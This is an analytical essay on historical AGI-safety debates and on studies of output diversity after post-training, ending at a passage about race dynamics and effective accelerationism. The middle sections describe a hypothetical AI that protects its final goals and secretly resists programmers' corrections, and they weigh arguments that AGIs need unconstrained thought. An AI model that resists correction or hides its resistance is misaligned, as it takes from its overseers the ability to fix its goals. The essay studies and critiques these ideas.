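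A machine that learns by reinforcement needs a source of reward. Hibbard proposed human happiness, with human unhappiness as the penalty. In this design, the machine's behavior can change without limit while the source of its reward stays the same, so learning alone doesn't change its values.

The weak point is how the machine detects happiness. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a failure in which a machine starts to value an internal indicator instead of what the indicator represents. For example, a machine that is rewarded for smiling faces might learn to produce smiles by any means.

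*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), sent to both SL4 and the AGI list on May 9, raised four objections to Yudkowsky's plan. One was that the plan relied on Bayesian reasoning, which adjusts the probability of a belief as evidence arrives. Hibbard considered this insufficient because he saw sensory experience and reinforcement learning as fundamental to intelligence. He also objected that the plan let programmers or the machine itself define words such as "good" and "mistaken", which would allow wealthy organizations to choose definitions that suited them. He wanted government regulation to prevent this.

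Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the next day that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, not the other way around. He admitted that his theory was incomplete but denied that he wanted permanent values. He wrote that a Friendly AI should be capable of moral improvement and should not have "a morality frozen in time". He was more afraid of people who thought that AIs do what they're told, because the machine "would not hear what they thought they had said".

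This answers critics who thought he wanted to fix a list of rules forever. It also makes Goertzel's problem harder, because a machine that may revise its morality can't treat every change as an error and needs a way to tell improvement from drift. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in 2001 that his whole plan was, in a way, about whether a Friendly AI's changing philosophy would stay knowably Friendly.

On August 17, the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore (2005) told the SL4 mailing list, in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, that an AI would need a motivational system underneath its intelligence. Without at least curiosity, he wrote, "it just lies in the crib and dribbles". That October he argued with Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, about designs whose behavior engineers could formally verify. Loosemore thought Wilson and others on the list were stuck in a "logic" approach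 to AI.

His alternative was a mind that works by satisfying many weak constraints, each of which others can outweigh. When someone reads a smudged word, for example, the shapes of the letters, the letters around them and the sense of the sentence each favor some readings over others. The reader settles on the word that best fits all these clues together.

In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a February 2 post to extropy-chat (the later form of the Extropians list), Loosemore (2011) explained how this could keep a machine safe. He pictured thought as many simple agents, each adjusting to its neighbors. Signals from the senses hold some agents in place, and a diffuse motivation system pushes on many others. If the machine starts out with empathy for humans, a bizarre new aim would have to break many constraints at once, so the system would settle back toward its original motives.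 He thought a cosmic ray was about as likely to make such a machine violent as to give a person a working third arm.

Loosemore attributed human selfishness and aggression to separate parts of the motivation system. He argued that evolution had added these parts and that an engineer could leave them out.

In Loosemore's picture, thinking consists largely of satisfying constraints, so adding more of them could make a mind both more capable and more stable. This fits Mitchell's argument that a learner needs some bias. But the claim about stability assumes that the constraints don't all fail together. Suppose a mind uses 11 constraints to judge whether an act is kind, and goes with the majority. If each constraint is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If all 11 come from the same misleading lessons and are always wrong together,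 the majority is wrong 1 time in 10. A cosmic ray is a favorable example for Loosemore because it damages one place, whereas a bad upbringing could affect every constraint.

Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further and dismissed as logically incoherent the scenarios in which an AGI programmed to be friendly does terrible harm. Some of those scenarios may well be incoherent. But a machine could also work from a consistent but wrong concept of friendliness, and then the absence of a contradiction wouldn't protect anyone.

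### Wang's argument from adaptation

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, gave the argument its strongest form in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). In April 2012, he debated AGI safety in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute.

Wang started from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment "under insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system meets situations that nobody prepared it for, and it has to act before it can consider everything it knows. Wang's own system, NARS, works on this assumption. It is called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System because it treats all its beliefs about the world as open to revision.

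The next step in the argument is that adaptation changes goals as well as beliefs. Suppose a household robot starts with the goal of keeping its owner healthy. It learns that fresh air is healthy, so it adopts the goal of opening the windows every morning. The new goal doesn't follow logically from the old one, because it also depends on a belief that may be false or out of date. The robot has no time to trace every goal back to its origin before acting, so it may open the windows when smoke is blowing in.

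For this reason, Wang thought it wrong to assume that a system's initial goals will always dominate its decisions. That year, in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) argued that an AGI should always have several separately specified goals, some of them vague and only partly achievable.

Wang argued that designers could control the goals a system develops only by controlling all its experience, which he considered practically impossible. Even fixed goals wouldn't fully determine what the system does, because its behavior also depends on its knowledge and resources. He conceded that fixing all three might guarantee safety, but the system would then be "just like today's ordinary (unintelligent) computer". He therefore expected safety to come mainly from educating the machine, and he compared designers who want a guarantee to parents who want a baby certain never to become a criminal.

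Wang gave two more reasons why nobody can guarantee that a machine will be friendly. People don't agree on what its goals should be, and a machine with good goals can still do damage out of ignorance. Both are serious problems, but neither shows that safety measures reduce intelligence.

Like Turing's remark about infallibility, Wang's argument applies to guarantees. He wrote that people should always do their best to make AI systems safer, so he didn't oppose measures that merely reduce the danger. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that people should build an AGI. One commenter on the dialogue thought that if building an AGI is like raising a child, it sounds like a bad idea, because children routinely grow up to be awful people.

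The claim that fixing a system's goals makes it an ordinary computer is weaker. Wang reached it by assuming that the system's knowledge and resources are fixed too, and a system that can't acquire knowledge can't learn. But designers might fix only the main goal. Samuel's checkers program had the fixed goal of winning, and it still learned to beat him. Wang could fairly answer that winning at checkers is an exact goal in a closed world, unlike keeping someone healthy.

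Today's language models are a harder case for him. Their parameters usually stay fixed while people use them, yet they solve problems that nobody prepared them for. They adapt within a conversation, because each answer depends on what came before. They can do this without lasting changes to what they learned in training, so a system can be fixed in one respect and flexible in another.

### Final goals and the means to them

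Muehlhauser answered Wang on April 19 by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience. For example, when the robot learns that smoke is harmful, it should stop opening the windows on smoky days because its final goal is still its owner's health.

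He argued that an advanced AGI would also have a reason to protect its final goals, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them. If the robot stops caring about its owner's health next year, the owner will probably be less healthy, and the robot can foresee this today.

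The distinction shows that a mind can change nearly all its plans and still pursue the same goal, so changing plans don't prove that no goal can last. It answers Wang only if the machine has clear final goals. In the kind of system he described, the original goals compete with later ones, and the machine may have no single standard for rejecting a change. A machine may also have reason to keep a goal but be unable to keep it. Goertzel's machine had every reason to stay Friendly, but small errors distorted its understanding of the concept.

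A machine that succeeds in protecting its goals may protect the wrong ones. Yudkowsky had raised this problem in the message that Fabulich answered in 2000. If the programmers made a mistake at the start, he asked, "How do you get the AI to let you change the goal system?" The change would interfere with whatever the machine was already trying to achieve, and the machine might realize it had to resist in secret.

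Fabulich replied that programmers could shut down a primitive machine, or give it the goal from the start of doing what they asked, even if they later changed their minds. Once shutting it down was no longer feasible, they could only try to persuade it. He saw no obvious way to detect secret resistance in an advanced machine except to watch it closely and ask it questions. A fixed goal therefore needn't make a machine less intelligent, but a more intelligent machine may be better at resisting attempts to change a bad goal.

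### Whether intelligence favors particular goals

Fabulich had hoped that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what it ought to want. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so nobody can count on this discovery. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and the same skill can serve very different goals. Muehlhauser imagined a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through the video game *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes. He was confident that it would succeed, and nothing about its intelligence would make it look for a worthier goal.

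If the thesis is right, a machine with the goal of being good to people can be as intelligent as one with any other goal. Wang called intelligence "morally neutral" and agreed that designers could implant any goals at the start. He denied only that those goals would keep controlling the machine's behavior. The thesis doesn't settle that question, because it concerns only which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not which ones will last or how to produce them.

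The word "almost" allows for goals that a mind is too simple to understand. Goertzel's young machine, for example, couldn't pursue human happiness before it had a concept of happiness. The thesis also depends on defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence can reject the thesis, but is then using a broader definition.

The thesis is also a poor reason to leave machines unconstrained. If greater intelligence doesn't lead to better goals, a machine free to choose its own goals may choose terrible ones and pursue them effectively.

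The thesis also allows that good goals can make an agent do worse on a particular task. In the earlier example of the faulty program, an honest agent would score lower than an equally intelligent one that was willing to use a colleague's password.

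## Whether constraint suppresses creativity

Dan Fabulich wanted a machine to be free to overwrite its goals in case it found better ones. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, goes further, claiming that a machine without that freedom isn't a general intelligence. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch (2012) wrote that what sets human brains apart from all other physical systems "cannot be specified" in the way programmers specify everything else a program does. He argues more fully against constraining an AGI in the essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019).

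### Why Deutsch wants every idea open

Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. For example, someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling must guess what the procedure is for before they can copy it. Deutsch argues that Bayesian reasoning can choose among existing guesses but can't supply a new one.

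Deutsch's next premise is that this search has no fixed objective. A chess program searches for checkmate, but someone looking for an explanation doesn't know what it will look like and may decide halfway through that a different question matters more. He thinks objectives are ideas too, and that thinkers revise them along with their other ideas. He concludes that a general intelligence has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that nobody can write a test in advance for whether its output is right.

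If nobody can specify the right output, nobody can list the thoughts that lead to it, so a designer who rules out some thoughts may rule out ones the machine needs. Deutsch concludes that for an AGI "the whole space of ideas must be open", and that programmers will have to give up training it to meet a testable objective.

He doesn't say this about ordinary AI. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from narrowing their search further to the moves likely to win. That fits Mitchell's point that a learner needs some bias. But a general intelligence could also decide to lose, play the most interesting move or invent a new game, all options that programmers have excluded from chess programs.

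Deutsch takes his evidence from prehistory, when people had the brains to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly did. He attributes this to cultures that trained children to dread anything new, until they could only carry out what tradition required. Nobody can observe how those children were raised, and Deutsch grants that larger populations progress faster, though he doubts that population size was ever the main factor. Even if he is right, a rule against helping people make nerve gas suppresses much less than those cultures did, since they suppressed nearly all novelty.

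He also objects on moral grounds. He counts any thinking machine as a person, so he thinks building one that cannot help playing chess would be like raising a child who cannot choose a path in life. That may be a good reason not to constrain an AGI, but it concerns how people should treat the machine and does not show that constraint would make it less intelligent.

### A scientist who may not run every experiment

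People can limit a set without being able to list its members. No one can list the next century's novels, but a publisher can refuse any over 300 pages and still have plenty of shorter ones to publish. So Deutsch needs a further premise, that any limit might exclude something essential.

A scientist who studies a deadly virus may think anything, including how the virus would spread through a city, but the law forbids her to infect people on purpose. The ban can be stated in one sentence even though nobody can list her future theories. She can still guess, criticize her guesses, change her question and even conclude that the ban is a mistake. By Deutsch's definition she is thinking, and she is as general an intelligence as any of her colleagues.

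She can still create explanations, but the ban may limit what she learns. Experiments are one way of criticizing a guess, and if she can't run the decisive one, she has to wait for a natural outbreak or work with animals. She may never settle the question. As with the agent that couldn't use a colleague's password, the best result she can reach may be worse than it would have been without the ban.

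Deutsch seems to accept limits on an AGI's access to physical resources. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some people are, and suggests that courts could fine them. He objects mainly to limits on thought, and his argument is stronger there because nobody can know which forbidden idea would have mattered. But a mind that couldn't think about one poison would lose a little chemistry, perhaps including a useful insight, and could still create explanations in almost every other field. A definition of general intelligence that excluded such a mind would also exclude a person with one unshakable taboo.

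A reader of the mathematician Olle Häggström's blog doubted that an aligned AGI could think everything a human can. Häggström (2022) replied in the comments that it could, because that is what it means to be an AGI. His answer is true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine. Yudkowsky's approach was to shape the machine's goals without restricting its thoughts. Deutsch would object that a goal chosen by the designers isn't the machine's own. But people don't choose their innate drives either, and they still revise many of their aims.

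A filter that blocks a chatbot's finished answer resembles the ban on experiments. Post-training is closer to what Deutsch fears, because it changes which ideas the model produces.

### What happens to variety after post-training

Researchers can observe a loss of variety by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. They call a severe loss "mode collapse".

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Versions trained with RLHF gave substantially less varied answers to a prompt than versions that had only imitated examples, but they handled unfamiliar kinds of input better. The study compared two forms of post-training, so it doesn't show how far either moved the model from its base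 version.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with Meta's own post-trained version and three versions trained with recipes called Tulu. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model gave 7 somewhat too often, and the post-trained versions gave it far more often. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. In lists of ten such numbers, the base model most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process does, while the post-trained versions most often produced none.

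The models then played two games against a program that could read the probability of each of their moves and choose the best reply. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the versions with 70 billion parameters.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
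| Tulu, with direct preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

These are large losses, although a model that could call an ordinary random-number generator would avoid them. Poems are closer to what people mean by creativity. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the base model and two of the post-trained versions. In all four contests, a base-model poem won for originality, but none won for pleasantness. When raters chose the poem they preferred, a base-model poem won once. Preference was almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08) and modestly correlated with pleasantness (0.34). Four contests with five poems from each model are a small test, and the best poem in a contest may not be typical. Most of the base model's poems ranked low on preference.

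In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Two finished assistants kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety. In story writing, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and each assistant's to about 2.6. An AI judge nevertheless preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

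Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. If a base model gets half of its 16 sums right and makes eight different mistakes, a model that gets them all right will look less varied, but losing those mistakes is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from a real narrowing of correct ones by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 percent of the loss was a real narrowing. The share was 57 to 64 percent on math problems and 83 percent on a test of following detailed instructions. They couldn't do this for stories, which have no correct answer.

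### How similar the models are to each other

If every model converges on the same ideas, people can't get more variety by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity. A score near 1 means two answers say almost the same thing. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

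In the best-known example, 25 models answered a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent. The answers also included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer comparisons.

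Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection was to the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and those naturally score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61 percent of all same-request pairs did, two to three times the share, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

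Neither team had a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human writers might do it nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model to write their answers.

### Safety training, raters' tastes and sampling settings

Post-training does several things at once, so safety training isn't necessarily the cause when a model's output becomes less varied afterward. It could plausibly contribute, though. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) examined the example answers in safety data and found heavy reuse of phrases such as "I'm sorry, but...", which gives the model little variety to learn from. That would explain why chatbots refuse in the same few words, but it would explain duller poems only if the effect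 spread beyond refusals.

Researchers could isolate the effect of safety training by post-training one base model twice on the same data, leaving the safety examples out of one version, and comparing how varied the two versions' answers are. Kirk, West, Karouzos and their co-authors didn't do this. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained LLaMA 7B by several methods on a mixture of ordinary and safety examples and measured both safety and variety. Some methods produced safer models than others, but average variety was similar across methods, although one of the three measures in that average did show differences. Because every method used the same safety examples, the experiment can't show how varied the answers would have been without them.

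Variety can fall without any safety training. In the summarization task that Kirk and colleagues used, raters had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts based on quality, not harmfulness.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss to the raters, who tend to favor familiar text. Training can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. Kirk and colleagues, like many others, rewarded a model for its predicted rating and penalized it for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β on the penalty. In the ideal solution to that problem, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by

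$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

where r is the predicted rating. Suppose, as an invented case, that a model starts out equally likely to give a familiar metaphor and a fresh one, and that raters pick the familiar one 60 percent of the time. The usual way of converting such choices into ratings gives a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05, which makes the multiplier about 3,300. The fresh metaphor would then appear about once in 3,300 answers, though 40 percent of raters liked it better. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but it moves in that direction. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the raters' taste would be the same.

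The examples a model imitates also affect how varied its answers are. One line of Olmo 3 models learned from answers written by two other AI models and lost 62 percent of its variety at that stage. Further training on answers from a wider range of sources reduced the loss to 38 percent. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency toward collapse and can leave answers either too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

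Sampling settings, which control how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities, can't explain the difference between base and post-trained models in Karouzos's experiments, because both used the same settings. Changing these settings also does little to restore variety. Raising the main one, temperature, makes unlikely words more likely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among several options, more than 94 percent of calls produced the same one. For some sets of options, the gap between the top score and the next exceeded 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use. At the ordinary temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the top option about 1.2 million times as likely as the next. Doubling the temperature still leaves it about 1,100 times as likely.

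### Getting variety back

A model that always picks the same option can often correctly describe the options as equally likely. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in a remedy they call verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. The user asks the model for a range of possible answers with a probability for each, and the user's own software can then draw one at random.

Simpler changes of wording also help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With these two prompts, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and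 the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made after training can't fix the loss of variety on their own. They tested this by switching off a model's written reasoning, which restored variety on almost none of their tasks. The result is a good reason to doubt that remedy, but it isn't evidence against better prompts.

Developers could also change the training. Versions of Olmo 3 trained only with automatic rewards, without imitation or preference training, kept 93 percent of the base model's variety. They were much less reliable, solving 50 to 61 percent of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93 percent for the best assistant. Their stories were no better than the base model's.

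### What this says about Deutsch's claim

Deutsch's claim is about which ideas a mind can reach, while these studies measure how often a model produces each one. A model can still reach an idea that turns up once in 100 answers, and someone who asks 300 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing it. On the grade-school math problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56 percent of the time on a single attempt and the best assistant 93 percent. When each had 16 attempts, all the versions solved between 94 and 97 percent of the problems. Post-training made the right answer much more likely but hardly changed which problems the model could solve. An idea that becomes a million times less likely is practically out of reach, though, so a severe enough collapse would matter to Deutsch's claim.

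Variety is not the same as creativity in Deutsch's sense, since a program that prints random letters produces great variety but explains nothing. Deutsch also never predicted that narrowing would harm today's systems. He wrote in 2019 that existing AI programs had become more capable by narrowing, and in Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview after ChatGPT appeared, he said that his view of AI and AGI was fundamentally unchanged. If chatbots are more like chess programs than people, we can learn little from their uniform poems about what constraints would do to a person.

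Mathematics is a better test, because a proof of an open conjecture is new knowledge. If a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests finds such a proof, the training hasn't removed its ability to make discoveries, even if it has made its metaphors less varied.

Deutsch could reply that a person chose the problem, and that a proof has the kind of fixed test that he says the search for explanations lacks. Both points are fair, but they support only a narrower claim, that a constrained machine can't decide which questions are worth asking. A proof also wouldn't rule out that the constraints limit the model in some way. To test that, someone would have to give the same problem to a version of the model without them.

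## Safety first or speed first: from the AGI disputes to accelerationism

A safe AGI might be as intelligent as an unsafe one and still take longer to build. People who put speed first consider that delay reason enough to object to safety requirements. Some fear that a less careful rival will finish first, and others point out that patients will die waiting for cures.

### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Ben Goertzel published the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. But when he wrote about his AGI work on his blog, commenters told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought building an AGI without a proof of its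 friendliness was much the same as killing everyone.

Goertzel called this belief the Scary Idea. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
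3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it. Futurists call this a hard takeoff.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He granted that the argument made sense for anyone who accepted these premises. He found the claim about random minds plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy with it. He doubted the other premises much more. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until some machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view on how a hard takeoff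 would turn out if the machine seemed friendly but had not been proved to be.

His point about values is the weakest of these. People have lived with many different values, but all of those values belonged to humans with similar bodies and needs. A machine's values could be wrong in ways that no person's values have ever been.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. The proof would need an exact definition of friendliness, and it would rest on current physical theory, which may be revised. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent machine running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. If so, requiring proof would prevent AGI rather than delay it, but this is an objection only to requiring guarantees, not to other safety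 measures.

His alternative was to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Once researchers had a solid theory, people could decide what to do next, and one option he listed was to pause AGI development. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) had already called for research on "primitive" AIs before anyone chose between a self-improving superintelligence and an AI dictator that would keep the peace. Pei Wang similarly held that safety research had to wait for AGI.

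Goertzel also saw harm in waiting, because people die every day and he was sure that advanced AGI could help cure diseases and extend life. He replied, half joking, "you're killing my grandma" to those who would avoid building it because of speculative dangers.

### The institute's side

Goertzel took up the dispute again in a written exchange with Muehlhauser, the institute's director, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He recalled that Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, had told his students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the low odds that a random mind would be friendly. He answered that nobody planned to build a random mind, and that designers would give the machine friendly-looking goals and raise it among people. By his account, she then retreated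 to the milder claim that any risk of extinction calls for great care.

Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after formalizing the arguments.

The danger doesn't depend on minds being built at random, though Goertzel was right that nobody builds them that way. People trying to build a friendly mind can still fail, as an archer can miss a small target. How small the target is depends on how fragile human values are, which was one of the premises in dispute.

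Yudkowsky gave a more specific argument in reply to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay by Sotala and a co-author that was online by January 2013. Sotala argued that a team willing to use imperfect techniques would probably beat one that waited for a perfect theory, so the institute should also develop imperfect safety measures for the messy systems that other people were building. He preferred a 40 percent chance of achieving 40 percent safety to a 10 percent chance of complete safety. If "40 percent safety" means a 40 percent chance of survival, the imperfect plan succeeds 16 percent of the time and the perfect one 10 percent.

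Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40 percent chance, and that he knew their real chance was zero. He denied that he was holding out for perfection. A self-improving machine might modify itself a billion times, he wrote, and if each change carries an independent risk of corrupting the machine's goals, corruption becomes almost certain. The risk per change could be no more than about 7 in 10 billion for the goals to have a 50 percent chance of surviving. Goertzel had raised much the same worry about Yudkowsky's own plan in 2002. Here too, the outcome depends on whether the risk falls as the machine improves and whether anyone repairs the errors.

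The institute, later renamed MIRI, admitted that safety would take time. In a 2013 meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow AI techniques, and that someone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different. He compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a structure that lets them guarantee certain limits on its behavior, even though another structure would be easier to design. Some of his colleagues had been more hopeful. According to Sotala, they expected research on friendliness to solve design problems that every AGI builder faces, and so to give the institute a decisive lead.

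Others at the meeting questioned how much of a system had to be designed around safety. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that a vision module built in the usual way would make an AGI dangerous. Jacob Steinhardt suggested that a team could add safety later in a project if more safety research had already been done. Yudkowsky accepted ordinary statistical learning in many components but wanted the most rigor in the parts that control how the machine modifies itself. He was pessimistic about adding friendliness to a system whose overall structure was already fixed. If Amodei and Steinhardt were right, the delay could be much shorter than Muehlhauser's comparison suggests.

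### Goertzel and Pitt's proposals

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, accepted that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI and looked for ways to improve the odds. They wanted teachers to give the machine moral instruction suited to its stage of development, as with children. They also suggested connecting it closely to the internet, where many people could help train it, and building a community of AGIs that could correct any member that went wrong. They conceded that the community would give no protection if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest. They also recommended a stable hierarchy of goals, although ten years earlier Goertzel had doubted that Yudkowsky's version would last.

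They leaned toward open development, in which anyone can read and change the code, because outsiders can then find flaws. They also saw risks in secrecy, since outsiders might seize a secret project by force or one of its members might defect. They acknowledged that terrorists could copy open code, and they thought it impossible to weigh these dangers against each other rigorously.

They also wanted an AGI's first rounds of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved, and admitted that this might hold the machine back. This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky's billion unchecked modifications. But they also urged researchers to start serious work on AGI as soon as possible. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas would yield an AGI much faster in twenty years. Starting early would make progress slow enough for ethical theory to keep up.

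Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project begun in 2012 would take ten years and the same project begun in 2032 would take two. Starting early gives researchers ten years with working prototypes instead of two. But it also brings AGI in 2022 instead of 2034, so they have 12 fewer years to prepare. Whether starting early is better depends on how much more they learn from prototypes than from theory.

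Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were unlikely to limit AGI. They expected that if one nation slowed down, others would speed up and take the economic advantage. They also thought officials would struggle to write a rule that banned early AGI without banning useful software such as search engines. They had trouble finding any broadly useful technology that rich countries had slowed because of speculative dangers. Nuclear power came closest, but they considered its economic benefits modest and its risks immediate.

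### A race with numbers

Suppose a team could build an AGI in 24 months without safety work, and that safety work would add 25 percent, for a total of 30 months. A rival that does no safety work will finish in 28 months. The team would finish four months before the rival if it skipped the safety work, and two months after if it didn't.

Fairly small changes to the example can reverse that result or make it worse:

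| Change to the example | Team with safety work | Rival | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 28 months | Rival, by 2 months |
| Safety work adds only 15 percent | 27.6 | 28 | Team, by 0.4 months |
| Half the safety work runs alongside other work | 27 | 28 | Team, by 1 month |
| The rival also spends 25 percent longer on safety | 30 | 35 | Team, by 5 months |
| The team publishes its methods, which saves the rival 4 months | 30 | 24 | Rival, by 6 months |

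In the last case, the team would only tie if it skipped the safety work, which is difficult for anyone who wants to develop openly and finish first.

Nobody can predict such dates to the month. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, the team has a 68 percent chance of finishing first without safety work and a 41 percent chance with it.

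The value of finishing first also varies. If the first system improves itself so fast that nobody catches up, as in Kokotajlo's race, a short delay can lose everything. But then what the first AGI does also matters a great deal.

Suppose the first system decides the future, and it has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its builders skipped safety work and a 10 percent chance if they did it. If the team and its rival both skip the work, the risk is 40 percent whoever wins. If only the team does it, the overall risk falls to about 28 percent, even though the rival is now more likely to win.

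A team that distrusts its rival might still prefer to hurry. If the team values a good outcome under its own control at 100 and a catastrophe at 0, skipping the safety work is better only if it values a good outcome under its rival at less than about 26. If it values a catastrophe at −100, doing the safety work is better even if it values its rival's success at 0.

These results depend on the assumed risks. Goertzel saw no good reason to think that an AGI not proven safe would probably be deadly, and if safety work barely changes the danger, delaying AGI to do it achieves little. Yudkowsky thought an AGI built without such work would almost certainly be dangerous. If he is right, a team gains nothing by finishing first with an unsafe system.

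### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several readers asked what it was. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the philosophy from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

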